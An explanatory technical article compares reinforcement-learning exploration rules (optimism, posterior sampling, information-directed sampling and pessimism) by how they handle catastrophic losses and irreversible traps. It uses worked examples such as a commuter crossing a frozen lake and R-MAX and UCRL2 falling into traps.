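# Optimism, Posterior Sampling and the Risk of Catastrophic Actions

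## What makes an action catastrophic for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies agents that learn by acting. The agent, such as a program or a robot, chooses an action, observes what happens, receives a number called the reward, and chooses again. It aims for a high total reward without being told beforehand which actions lead to one, so it needs a rule for acting while it is still unsure how its environment works. Researchers have proposed several such rules, including optimism in the face of uncertainty, posterior sampling, information-directed sampling and pessimism, and have mostly compared them by how quickly they lead to good behaviour. The comparison changes when some action does harm that no later learning can undo, because an agent that learns quickly by trying actions may try that one too.

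### Bandits and decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at random, and the player wants the largest total over many pulls without knowing any arm's average payout. A website that chooses among banner ads has the same problem, where each ad is an arm and each click is a payout of 1.

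Pulling an arm changes what the player knows but doesn't change the machine. In a Markov decision process (from here on, a decision process), actions also have lasting consequences. The environment is always in some state, and the agent's action affects both the reward and the next state. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, use the example of a commuter who does not know how long each road takes. If she decides turn by turn, each junction is a state, each turn is an action, and every minute on the road reduces her reward. A side street may save her a minute now but leave her in a jam two junctions later.

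A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation. Its value at a given point is the total reward the agent can expect from then on by following it, often with later rewards counting for less. An episode is a stretch of activity after which the agent starts again, as the commuter does each morning at her front door.

Regret is the reward an agent has lost compared with always acting optimally in the true environment. A learner cannot avoid some regret, so theorists ask that it grow more slowly than time, which makes the average loss per step shrink towards zero. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Auer, Jaksch and Ortner compare the learner with an optimal agent that follows its own path from the start. They point out that Strehl and Littman had earlier made the comparison only along the learner's path. If a driver gets permanently stuck in a ditch, regret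 measured from the start keeps growing, but Strehl and Littman's measure adds no further regret because even an optimal driver could do no better from there.

### Hypotheses, exploring and exploiting

A hypothesis, or world-model, is a possible account of how the environment responds to actions and what rewards it gives. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and updates these probabilities based on what it observes. The updated probabilities are the posterior.

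In an example with numbers from Russo and colleagues' tutorial, the site has shown two banner ads a thousand times each, for 600 and 400 clicks, and a third only five times, for 2 clicks. The posterior is now narrow for the first two ads, around click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and wide for the third. A click rate of 0.7 is still plausible for the third ad but practically ruled out for the second. The plausible set consists of the hypotheses that a rule still takes into account. Auer and colleagues include every decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are statistically close to the averages observed so far. Another design keeps the most probable hypotheses up to a fixed share of the posterior.

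The site can exploit its existing data by showing the first ad, or explore by showing the third, which will probably lose a few clicks but may turn out to be better. If it only exploits, it will show the first ad forever without learning whether the third really has a rate of 0.7. In this example, though, each wrong guess loses at most one click.

### Why theory assumes that mistakes are recoverable

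Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent can recover from any error. Under that assumption, the agent can ignore risk and try every kind of behaviour, because it has time to make up for any short-term losses.

In bandits, the assumption is that rewards are bounded. If each mistake loses at most a fixed amount of reward, a limited number of mistakes has a negligible effect on the average reward over enough rounds. Bounding the expected reward is enough, so individual payouts can vary widely.

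Bounded rewards are not enough to prevent catastrophe in a decision process, because one action can lead to a bad state that lasts. One remedy is to reset the agent. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) divides time into episodes of known length, each with a fresh starting state, so a mistake can reduce rewards only until its episode ends. Auer and colleagues use no resets but require that the agent can get from any state to any other. Their measure of difficulty, the diameter, is the average number of steps the quickest policy needs between the two states that are hardest to connect. A learner that enters a "bad part" of the environment may lose about that many steps' worth of reward before it gets back. If there is no way back, the diameter is infinite, and a guarantee stated in terms of it places no limit on the loss.

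Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, define recoverability in a way that also applies to environments without neat, observable states. Their definition compares an agent that always acts optimally with one that follows the worst possible policy until some moment and then switches to the optimal one. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the rewards the two can expect from that moment on shrinks to zero as the switch happens later. The severity of a mistake depends heavily on how far ahead the agent looks. A hole that takes a hundred steps to climb out of is a minor setback for an agent that plans thousands of steps ahead, but close to permanent for one that plans only ten steps ahead.

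Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that assuming every state is reachable from every other removes danger by definition, because every mistake then has a remedy. They compare this with assuming that noise follows a bell curve. An algorithm that assumes a bell curve often does only slightly worse on real noise, but one that assumes recoverability may fail completely in an environment without it, because its designers ruled out the possibility of complete failure.

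Whether a mistake is recoverable can also depend on whether we consider the learning agent or the person its action affects. Lai and Robbins call clinical trials a "more worthy setting" for the bandit problem than slot machines, with treatments for arms and patients for pulls. In the model, a failed treatment is one low payout in a long series, and the next patient starts afresh, but the patient who received the treatment may not recover.

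### Traps and large losses

A trap is a state, or set of states, that gives poor reward and that the agent can never leave. In *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a collection of simulated robot tasks, the trap is a region along the robot's route that pulls it inward with more force than its motors can produce. A robot that enters too slowly to come out the other side is stuck there permanently. The benchmark varies the region's size, from a fully reversible environment to the largest irreversible one, but the robot can always reach its goal by a safe path. A larger trap therefore makes the task harder for a robot that strays from the best path, as learners do, but not for one that already knows that path.

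Destruction is the extreme case. Cohen and colleagues don't define it exactly, but suggest it could mean either that all later rewards are zero or that the agent's actions no longer affect its observations or rewards.

A catastrophic action causes harm that the agent cannot make up for later, because the harm is permanent or too large. Liaw and Plaut give the examples of a medical robot that makes a fatal mistake in surgery and a self-driving car that cannot compensate for a deadly crash by driving more carefully afterwards. A modeller can represent either event as a trap or as a single enormous negative reward.

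The loss at each step in a trap may be quite small. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent loses at most 1 per step, but it keeps losing at every step from then on, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Because the agent can't leave the trap, what it learns by falling in comes too late to help.

An agent can still learn after a single large loss. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes a bandit in which one arm sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes −1000. The paper calls it a trap bandit, although the agent never gets stuck in a state and can choose any arm in the next round. At a reward of 1 per round, the agent needs a thousand good rounds to offset one such loss, so it can recover over a million rounds but not over a hundred. Liaw and Plaut cap gains at 1 but put no limit on losses, because in high-stakes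 work gains tend to level off while losses can keep growing.

The four rules respond differently to these two kinds of harm. When the agent can continue after a large loss, the relevant factors are how often a rule repeats the mistake and whether it accounts for the size of the loss. Posterior sampling, for instance, picks an action with the probability that it is the best one, so a disaster ten times worse does not by itself make the agent more careful. For a trap, the relevant measure is the probability that the agent ever enters it.

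Harm can also be represented separately from the reward, as in a constrained decision process, where the agent receives a cost signal whose expected total must stay below a limit. Liaw and Plaut note that this captures irreparable errors only if the limit is zero or close to it, since a higher limit allows a few such errors.

### Dangerous hypotheses and neglected warnings

Suppose the commuter's most direct route to work in winter crosses a frozen lake. One of her hypotheses is that the ice is thick enough to drive on, which would make the lake by far the fastest route, but the ice is actually thin. Her thick-ice hypothesis is a dangerous hypothesis, meaning a false one under which a catastrophic action looks best.

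False hypotheses that overrate some course of action are common, and in a recoverable environment they are useful because they lead the agent to explore. Cohen and colleagues describe how posterior sampling rules them out. The agent eventually samples such a hypothesis, follows the policy that it wrongly rates above the others, and sees the prediction fail. Testing a mistaken hypothesis about a side street wastes ten minutes, but testing one about the lake causes the catastrophe itself.

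The commuter can also drown when one of her hypotheses correctly predicts the danger. She may have considered that the ice was thin, but given it a one in a hundred chance and driven across anyway. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports this failure in the bandit with the −1000 payout. When the prior was badly wrong, Bayesian agents at first treated the world as mostly safe and repeatedly pulled the harmful arm.

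Either way she acts on a false account of the ice, so the two failures are easy to confuse, but they have different causes. An agent that chases an unlikely dangerous hypothesis has mostly sound beliefs and a decision rule that makes it act against them. When an agent neglects a true warning, it does act on its beliefs, but they are mostly unsound.

The remedies can also conflict. Removing improbable hypotheses from the plausible set keeps an optimistic agent from acting on a remote possibility that the ice is thick. But it may also remove a true but improbable hypothesis that the ice is thin, and then a pessimistic agent no longer guards against that danger. Taking every warning seriously can hurt performance, too. In a relatively safe version of the same bandit, the agent that planned for the worst case had substantially higher regret than the ordinary ones. A false warning can also last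 indefinitely, because a driver who stays off the lake learns nothing about the ice.

No rule can avoid both failures on its own. Liaw and Plaut describe the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions brings unlimited reward, the other brings unlimited loss, and the agent can only guess which is which. A guarantee against catastrophe therefore needs a further assumption. The agent may know the danger in advance, have an action that it knows to be safe, or be able to ask a mentor, a person or trusted policy that chooses an action for it.

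### The four rules

An agent that uses posterior sampling draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if that hypothesis were true. Russo and colleagues trace the method, also called Thompson sampling, to Thompson's 1933 proposal for allocating treatments in clinical trials.

An agent that follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty acts on the most favourable hypothesis it considers plausible. Lai and Robbins used this idea in 1985, with upper confidence bounds on each bandit arm's average payout.

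Information-directed sampling chooses actions to minimise squared expected regret divided by the information gained about which action is best. Russo and Van Roy (2017) developed the method in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, building on work they first posted in 2014.

A pessimistic agent chooses the policy whose worst result across the plausible set is best. Planning for the worst case is much older, but this form became common around 2020 in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions itself.

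## What does each rule do when one option may be a disaster?

A problem with two actions and two hypotheses shows how the rules differ and can be solved by hand. In every round, an agent chooses between a safe action, which always pays 0.5, and a risky one, which pays 1 if hypothesis G (for good) is true and −L if hypothesis B (for bad) is true. A single try of the risky action reveals which hypothesis is true. For the commuter, the safe action is taking the road around the lake and the risky one is crossing the ice, which is thick under G and thin under B. If she falls through, she climbs out and takes the road from then on. L is the size of the loss, and the two values compared are 10 and 1000.

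### The rules as one-step formulas

Write $w(h)$ for the posterior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $r_h(a)$ for the average reward that action $a$ brings in one round if $h$ is true. The plainest way to choose is by expected value, which averages over all hypotheses:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_h w(h)\, r_h(a)$$

Here "arg max" means the action that makes the expression largest. Russo and colleagues call this kind of agent greedy because it chooses the action with the highest expected reward now and never tries an action just to learn about it.

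Optimism, as *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines it, values each action at the highest level that is statistically plausible. With $P$ for the plausible set, the agent takes

$$\arg\max_a \max_{h \in P} r_h(a)$$

A pessimistic agent gives each action its worst value in the set instead:

$$\arg\max_a \min_{h \in P} r_h(a)$$

*Structural models for policy-making* (2021) traces this maximin choice to Wald (1950) and to Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989). The plausible set can be a confidence set, but in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) add hypotheses from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds a fixed level such as 95%. Unlike the one-step version, their full agent compares policies over its whole future and can defer to a mentor.

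Under posterior sampling, the agent draws one hypothesis $h$ with probability $w(h)$ and takes the action with the largest $r_h(a)$. It therefore chooses each action with the probability that the action is best, which is why the method is also called "probability matching". For the three banner ads with 600, 400 and 2 clicks, Russo and colleagues put these probabilities at about 0.82, 0 and 0.18.

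Information-directed sampling needs two quantities for each action. The expected regret $\Delta(a)$ is the reward the agent expects to lose this round by choosing $a$ and not the best action. The information gain $g(a)$ is the expected drop in the agent's uncertainty about which action is best, measured as entropy. The rule then selects a set of probabilities $\pi$ for the actions:

$$\arg\min_\pi \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

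where $\Delta(\pi)$ and $g(\pi)$ are the averages under those probabilities. Russo and Van Roy describe the ratio as squared regret per bit of information, and prove that the agent never needs to randomise over more than two actions.

### When the disaster is probable

Suppose G has probability 0.1 and B has probability 0.9. The expected reward of the risky action is 0.1 − 0.9L, which is −8.9 for L = 10 and −899.9 for L = 1000. An agent that maximizes expected reward stays on the road in both cases.

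B has only 90% of the posterior probability, so a 95% plausible set also contains G. An optimistic agent values the risky action at 1, its reward under G, and takes it in the first round however large L is. A pessimistic agent with the same set values the action at −L and refuses it. The pessimistic agent learns nothing by taking the road, so it never changes its choice.

If the probability of G were 0.03 instead, the cut-off would keep the optimist on the road too, because B alone would fill the set. But some optimistic rules have no fixed cut-off. Bayes-UCB, one of the algorithms Russo and Van Roy use for comparison, values an action in round $t$ at the $1 - 1/t$ quantile of its posterior, a level that rises with time. In this example, the value of the risky action jumps from −L to 1 once $1/t$ drops below the probability of G. If that probability is 0.1, the agent stays on the road for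 ten rounds and drives onto the ice in the eleventh. If it is 0.001, the agent first drives onto the ice in round 1001.

In each round, a posterior-sampling agent draws G with probability 0.1, and when it does, it takes the risk, whatever the value of L. It learns nothing from safe rounds, so this probability stays at 0.1 until it first takes the risk. The probability that it has not yet done so after $n$ rounds is $0.9^n$, which is 0.109 after 21 rounds and 0.098 after 22. The probability that it has taken the risk therefore first exceeds 0.9 at round 22.

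Posterior sampling is close to the best possible policy if we count mistakes, meaning choices of any action other than the best one. Sellke and Valiant (2026), in *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes*, prove that it makes at most twice as many expected mistakes as any other policy, provided that the arms of the bandit are independent and change only when played. Over a long run of the lake problem, trying the ice at once makes the fewest expected mistakes, 0.9. Posterior sampling makes 1.8, the most the theorem allows. Half of these come from the try itself, and half from the case where the ice is thick and the agent spends an average of nine rounds on the road before trying it. But a count of mistakes gives a wasted round on the road the same weight as a loss of 1000, and the policy that makes the fewest mistakes here takes the risk as readily as the optimist does.

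### How information-directed sampling sets its odds

The best action gives a reward of 1 under G and 0.5 under B. The safe action therefore has regret 0.5 under G and 0 under B, so its expected regret is $\Delta_S = 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$. The risky action has regret 0 under G and L + 0.5 under B, so its expected regret is $\Delta_R = 0.9(L + 0.5)$, which is 9.45 for L = 10 and 900.45 for L = 1000.

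Only the risky action provides information. If the agent takes it with probability $q$, and $g_R$ is what it learns from a try, the ratio to minimise is

$$\frac{\left(\Delta_S + q(\Delta_R - \Delta_S)\right)^2}{q\, g_R}$$

Since $g_R$ is a constant, it has no effect on which $q$ is best. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives

$$q = \frac{\Delta_S}{\Delta_R - \Delta_S}$$

This is 0.05/9.40, or about 0.0053, for L = 10 and 0.05/900.40, or about 0.000056, for L = 1000. If the risky action's regret is less than twice the safe action's, the ratio is still falling when $q$ reaches 1, so the agent takes the risk with certainty.

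Multiplying both sides of the formula by $\Delta_R - \Delta_S$ shows that the expected extra loss from experimenting in each round equals $\Delta_S$, the expected loss from playing safe. With G at 0.1, the expected extra loss is 0.05 per round, whether the possible loss is 10 or 1000. The agent therefore experiments about a hundred times less often when the possible loss is a hundred times larger.

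*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025) arrives at the same figure without any measure of information. It seeks the policy that minimises the sum of squared expected regret over all future rounds, and solves the problem exactly when one of two arms is already known. The resulting agent pulls the unknown arm with a probability equal to that arm's expected advantage, counting cases where it is worse as zero, divided by the absolute difference between the two arms' average rewards, capped at 1. For the lake, the numerator is again 0.05 and the denominator 9.40 or 900.40. The odds therefore stay small even when the agent plans beyond the next round, at least in a bandit, where only the agent's knowledge carries over from one round to the next.

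The caution depends on randomising, however. Kirschner and Krause (2018), in *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, propose a deterministic variant that scores each action separately and takes the one with the lowest ratio. They recommend it because it takes less computation and often performs about as well. But with the regrets and information gains above, the deterministic agent would drive onto the ice in the first round, because the safe action has positive regret and no information gain, which makes its ratio infinite, while the risky action's ratio is finite for every L.

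Russo and Van Roy show why a rule that depends only on the posterior has trouble without randomness. In their example, one arm is known to give a reward of 1 half the time, and the other does so with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. If the rule picks the known arm once, the posterior doesn't change, so the rule picks that arm forever. A rule that avoids this by always picking the unknown arm can never settle on the known one. Randomising lets the agent try the unknown arm rarely without giving it up.

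### When the disaster is improbable

Now let B have probability 0.03 and G 0.97, so that the danger is a neglected warning.

G alone now exceeds the 95% threshold, so B drops out of the plausible set. The pessimistic agent considers only G, under which the risky action gives a reward of 1, so it takes the risk for any L. The optimist does the same, because the best and worst cases coincide when only one hypothesis is left. A posterior-sampling agent takes the risk with probability 0.97 in the first round and has almost certainly taken it by the end of the second.

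The expected reward of the risky action is 0.97 − 0.03L. An agent that maximizes expected reward takes this action when L = 10, because its expected reward of 0.67 is more than the safe 0.5, and refuses it when L = 1000, because its expected reward is then −29.03.

For information-directed sampling, the safe action's expected regret rises to 0.97 × 0.5 = 0.485. The risky action's expected regret is 0.03(L + 0.5). When L = 10, this is 0.315, which is less than twice the safe action's regret, so the agent takes the risky action with probability 1. When L = 1000, it is 30.015, and the probability falls to 0.485/(30.015 − 0.485), or about 0.016.

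The table gives the probability of taking the risky action in each round, until the first try settles which hypothesis is true.

| Rule | B at 0.9, L = 10 | B at 0.9, L = 1000 | B at 0.03, L = 10 | B at 0.03, L = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimism, 95% set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Information-directed sampling | 0.0053 | 0.000056 | 1 | 0.016 |
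| Pessimism, 95% set | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

### Which rules respond to the size of the loss

Raising L from 10 to 1000 changes the table only in the rows for expected value and information-directed sampling. Both average over every hypothesis, so a large enough loss affects them even if it is improbable. The other rules use one hypothesis at a time. *Structural models for policy-making* makes the same distinction between maximin, which judges a policy at a single point of the uncertainty set, and expected utility, which uses the whole set. Optimism also uses a single point, but the best one instead of the worst, and posterior sampling picks one at random.

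The two rules that respond to L have different thresholds. With B at 0.03, the expected-value agent starts to refuse the risky action once L passes about 15.7. The information-directed sampling agent takes it with probability 1 until L reaches about 31.8, because it also values the information gained from trying it. At L = 20, the risky action is worth only 0.37 on average, but the information-directed agent takes it at once.

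Posterior sampling can give up reward to explore even when it has nothing to gain from exploring. Qu and colleagues give the example of one arm with an estimated average reward of 1 and a variance of 100, and another with an estimate of −1 and a variance of 0.01. Pulling the first arm offers both more expected reward and more information. But posterior sampling chooses each arm with the probability that it is the better one, and the first arm's true average could easily be below −1, so the agent still pulls the second arm about 42% of the time. The rule accounts for uncertainty about which arm is better, but not for how much reward the agent loses by resolving it.

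Value-at-risk, a measure used in finance, is insensitive to L in the same way as a 95% pessimist. An action's value-at-risk at the 95% level is the highest payoff that it reaches or exceeds with probability at least 0.95. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) proves that this equals the best worst-case payoff obtainable by choosing a set of outcomes with 95% coverage. When B is 0.03, the risky action pays 1 with probability 0.97, so its value-at-risk is 1 for every L, whatever happens in the remaining 3%.

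A designer could raise the threshold to 98%, which brings B back into the set. The pessimist then refuses the risky action at L = 1000, but also at L = 10 and even at L = 0, where that action would yield 0.97 on average and the only possible loss is the 0.5 given up to take it. In this example, the pessimist's choice depends on the size of the set and hardly at all on the size of the loss. The size of the loss would matter to a pessimist choosing between two dangerous actions, since it would prefer a worst case of −10 to one of −1000, as long as both hypotheses were in the set.

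Large losses also weaken the guarantees. Russo and Van Roy prove their regret bounds for rewards that vary by at most 1, and the same bounds hold for posterior sampling. With L = 1000, the rewards vary by 1001, so the bound becomes 1001 times larger. For the lake with G at 0.1, the bound on expected regret is about 571 times the square root of the number of rounds. An agent that never leaves the road has an expected regret of 0.05 per round, so the bound falls below the regret of staying on the road only after about 130 million rounds.

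### How long the agent waits

With G at 0.1, a safe round leaves the posterior unchanged, so the information-directed agent's probability of trying the ice stays the same from round to round. Even at 0.000056 per round, the agent will eventually try the ice with probability 1. The average wait is 900.40/0.05, or about 18,000 rounds, for L = 1000 and 188 rounds for L = 10.

Whether this is a mistake depends on how many rounds remain. Trying the ice lowers the agent's expected reward by 900.40 in that round. It also has a 0.1 chance of revealing a better route that earns 0.5 more in each later round, an average gain of 0.05 per round. The try therefore raises total expected reward if more than about 18,000 rounds follow (900.40 / 0.05). The average wait before the agent tries the ice is the same quotient, so the agent tends to try it at about the round by which an agent that tried it at the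 start would have made up the expected loss.

However, the rule doesn't account for how many rounds are left. Over a life of 1000 rounds, the expected loss from a try exceeds its expected benefit, yet the information-directed agent still makes one with probability about 0.054. The knowledge-gradient rule, another of Russo and Van Roy's comparisons, does account for the horizon. It adds to an action's expected reward the improvement that one observation would bring to the next decision, multiplied by the rounds remaining. On the lake it makes exactly the right choice, refusing with fewer than 18,000 rounds to go and trying at once with more. But it works so well only because one try resolves the uncertainty. In Russo and Van Roy's example with the known arm, when the unknown arm is unlikely enough to be the better one, no single observation can change the decision, so the rule assigns no value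 to experimenting and never does it, however long the horizon.

The same reasoning makes an agent that goes by expected value too cautious when B is improbable. If L = 1000 and B has probability 0.03, trying the route is worthwhile when at least about 61 rounds follow. This agent refuses even with a million rounds left, so it never learns whether the route is better, which is 97% likely.

This all assumes that the commuter climbs out of the water. Suppose instead that under B she is trapped and gets a reward of 0 in every later round. If B has probability 0.9, each later round adds an expected gain of 0.05 from the chance that the ice holds and an expected loss of 0.45 from the chance that it doesn't. Trying the ice is therefore not worthwhile at any horizon, and a longer horizon makes it worse. The one-step formula omits the later rounds, so $q$ is still 0.000056 for L = 1000, and if the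 ice is thin the agent ends up in the trap with probability 1.

A trap with no large loss at the start is even more dangerous to the information-directed agent. If falling in only means a reward of 0 from then on, then L = 0, the risky action's expected regret for the round is only 0.45, and $q$ rises to 0.05/0.40, or 0.125. The agent enters after eight rounds on average, while an agent that maximizes expected value stays out, because the risky action's expected reward is 0.1 and the safe action's is 0.5. A designer can make the information-directed agent wait longer by adding the loss from all later rounds to L, but its probability of trying the risky action stays above zero for any finite L.

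## Why do optimistic learners walk into traps?

An optimist facing a single choice assigns the ice a reward of 1, because that is the reward under one plausible hypothesis. An agent that plans over many steps must also assume something about where each action leads. If it is optimistic about that too, it expects an untried action to bring high rewards for the rest of its plan, so it will rarely choose a familiar road instead.

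### R-MAX on a frozen lake

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) turned this idea into a simple algorithm. R-MAX keeps a model of the environment in which every action in every state starts as unknown. In the model, an unknown action gives the maximum possible reward and leads to a fictitious state where the agent receives that reward forever. The agent works out the best plan for a fixed number of steps, follows it and records what happens. Once it has tried an action in a state often enough, it marks that action as known there and replaces the fictitious outcome with the observed one.

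Suppose the commuter's world has three states: home, office and lake bottom. The road takes her from home to the office or back and gives a reward of 0.5. The ice looks like a short cut from either side, but it breaks, gives a reward of 0 and leaves her at the lake bottom. The lake bottom is a trap because neither action there moves the car or gives any reward. The maximum reward is 1, and the agent plans ten steps ahead. Because nothing is random, one try is enough to make an action known.

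The table shows the highest ten-step total that the agent's model predicts for a plan starting with each action.

| Step | State | Road first | Ice first | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home | 10 | 10 | Road (tie) | Office, reward 0.5 |
| 2 | Office | 10 | 10 | Road (tie) | Home, reward 0.5 |
| 3 | Home | 9.5 | 10 | Ice | Lake bottom, reward 0 |
| 4 | Lake bottom | 10 | 10 | Road (tie) | Lake bottom, reward 0 |
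| 5 | Lake bottom | 9 | 10 | Ice | Lake bottom, reward 0 |
| 6 | Lake bottom | 0 | 0 | Either | Lake bottom, reward 0 |

In step 3 the agent already knows that the road works. Driving back and forth would earn 5 over ten steps, but the model predicts 10 for the ice. Even the plan that starts with the road has a predicted return of 9.5 because it crosses the ice from the office one step later.

By step 6 the agent's model is correct about everything the agent has tried, including that crossing from home ends at the lake bottom. The agent would not make that crossing again, but it never returns home, and it loses 0.5 per step from then on.

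Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that R-MAX always either earns close to the best possible average reward or has a good chance of trying something unknown. Since the number of unknown actions is limited, the exploring must end. Their theorem holds even on the lake, but only because they define the best possible reward using each policy's value from the worst starting state. Here that state is the lake bottom, where every policy earns 0, so the sunken agent counts as optimal.

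They defend this choice with an example much like the lake, in which every action except the right one leads to a state of very low value. Without prior knowledge, they argue, an agent can't tell which action is right until it has tried the others, so it can only learn to behave well in states that it can visit many times. They consider their results interesting mainly for environments where every state can be reached from every other.

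### How UCRL2 picks its imagined world

R-MAX treats an action as either wholly unknown or known. UCRL2, the algorithm for which Auer and colleagues introduced the diameter, moves gradually from one to the other. It calculates the average reward and the transition frequencies for each action in each state, and puts a margin around each estimate. After $n$ tries, the margin for transitions is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{14\,S \log(2At/\delta)}{n}}$$

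where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $t$ the current step and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. Together, these margins define the plausible set.

UCRL2 then chooses the process from this set and the policy that together give the highest long-run average reward. For each action, it shifts as much probability as the margin allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. The agent follows the resulting policy until it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state, then recalculates everything.

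The margins are wide at first. The measure of distance between two sets of transition probabilities never exceeds 2, so a margin above 2 excludes nothing. On the lake, with $\delta$ at 0.05, an agent at step 1000 needs 119 tries of the ice from home before it can rule out that the ice always leads safely to the office, but it has only one try.

### Why being wrong usually pays

In an environment with resets, the standard proof that optimism works compares three values for each episode. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, set it out as a general recipe. Let $V^*$ be the value of the best policy in the true environment, $\tilde V$ the value that the agent's policy has in its imagined environment, and $V$ the value that the same policy has in the true one. The regret for the episode is

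$$V^* - V = \underbrace{(V^* - \tilde V)}_{\text{optimism}} + \underbrace{(\tilde V - V)}_{\text{estimation}}$$

The optimism term is at most zero whenever the plausible set contains the true environment, because the agent picks the highest value in the set. The agent's regret is therefore no larger than the estimation term, which is the value it expects minus the value it gets. In step 3 on the lake, the best policy earns 5 over the next ten steps, while the agent expects 10 and gets 0. The optimism term is −5 and the estimation term is 10, so the regret is 5.

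When an optimistic agent earns less reward than it expected, the shortfall is useful because it can only come from a state and action where the model was wrong, and the agent has just collected data there. After $n$ tries the error is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Over $T$ steps and all $SA$ combinations of state and action, these errors add up to a total of the order of $\sqrt{SAT}$, multiplied by a factor for how much reward one error can lose. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

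This sum assumes that the agent will face the same choice again with better data. That is true if someone resets the commuter to her front door every morning, and the benefit of taking the road on all the later days then outweighs one bad day on the ice. In the trap, the agent can't use the data it gained because it never gets to choose from home again.

### Where the proof needs a way back

Auer and colleagues don't assume resets, so they have to limit the damage from an error in some other way. If the agent is wrong about how likely an action is to lead to one state rather than another, the damage depends on how much the two states differ in value. They show that the imagined values of two states never differ by more than the diameter $D$, the average travel time between the two states that are hardest to connect. This is because an agent in the worse state can travel to the better one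 in at most $D$ steps on average, losing at most 1 unit of reward per step.

With this cap, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34\,D S \sqrt{A T \log(T/\delta)}$$

Suppose the commuter could climb out of the lake, making the diameter 100. With $\delta$ at 0.05, the bound would drop below the largest possible loss, 1 per step, only after about 5.3 billion steps. The number of steps grows slightly faster than the square of the diameter, and when the diameter is infinite the bound never becomes informative. A better proof could not remove the diameter altogether, because Auer and colleagues also show that, for any algorithm and any large enough diameter, some environment causes an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$.

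At the bottom of the lake, where there is no route back, UCRL2's estimation term never shrinks. The margin for the lake bottom narrows as the agent sits there but never reaches zero, so the imagined world always includes some small chance of escape. Suppose that in this world the chance is 0.01 per step and the agent earns 0.5 per step once it is out. Escape then takes 100 steps on average, so being out is worth 50 more than being in. The estimation term is the error in the escape probability times this difference, which is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 per step. More data reduce the error and increase the value of escaping in the same proportion. When the chance of escape falls to 0.001, the average wait rises to 1,000 steps and the term is 0.001 × 500, which is again 0.5.

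A diameter can also be infinite because the agent can never enter some states. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 states are combinations that no ride can produce. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) found that UCRL assigns such states the maximum reward and keeps trying to reach them, so its regret grows in proportion to time. Their algorithm, TUCRL, rules out a transition to a never-visited state once the agent has tried the action often enough without seeing that transition. This works in the taxi example but not in the commuter example, because they assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach.

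Optimism can fail even in a bandit, where the agent is always free to choose again, if there is no limit on how large a loss can be. Many bandit algorithms begin by pulling every arm once, but Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always takes the risky action in the first round can have infinite expected regret. In their example, the loss grows with how unfamiliar the situation is, and extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average first-round loss infinite, which later rounds cannot offset.

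### Imagined worlds that are too good

UCRL2 gives each action in each state its own margin of error, then assumes the best value within every margin at once. The combined assumptions can describe an environment better than any that is plausible given all the data.

Osband and Van Roy illustrate this with a problem that involves no decisions. Each episode, the agent moves from a starting state to one of many others with equal probability. Half of those states give a reward of 1 and half give 0, so the true value is 0.5. With 100 such states and 1000 episodes, the agent visits each state about ten times. The average of all 1000 outcomes is accurate to about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. A separate margin for each state has to be about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. An optimistic agent that adds 0.32 to all 100 estimated rewards overstates the value by 0.32, or by less if it knows that no reward exceeds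 1. Any one estimate could be too low by that much, but 100 independent estimates would almost never all be too low.

Osband and Van Roy picture the separate margins as a rectangle and the combinations that fit the data as an ellipse. The optimist picks a corner of the rectangle, and the corners lie further outside the ellipse as the number of states grows. In their simulations with 1000 episodes of data, UCRL2's estimates became badly inflated with more states, even when the agent knew every transition probability and only the rewards were uncertain. Longer episodes had a similar effect, because the agent is separately optimistic about each step.

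An optimist could use the ellipse instead, but the calculation may be impractical. Even in linear bandits, a simpler setting, finding the most favourable point of such a set can be NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. Many researchers therefore shrink the margins. Osband and Van Roy scaled them by factors as small as 0.01, which sometimes sped up learning, but with the smallest factors some runs never settled on a good policy.

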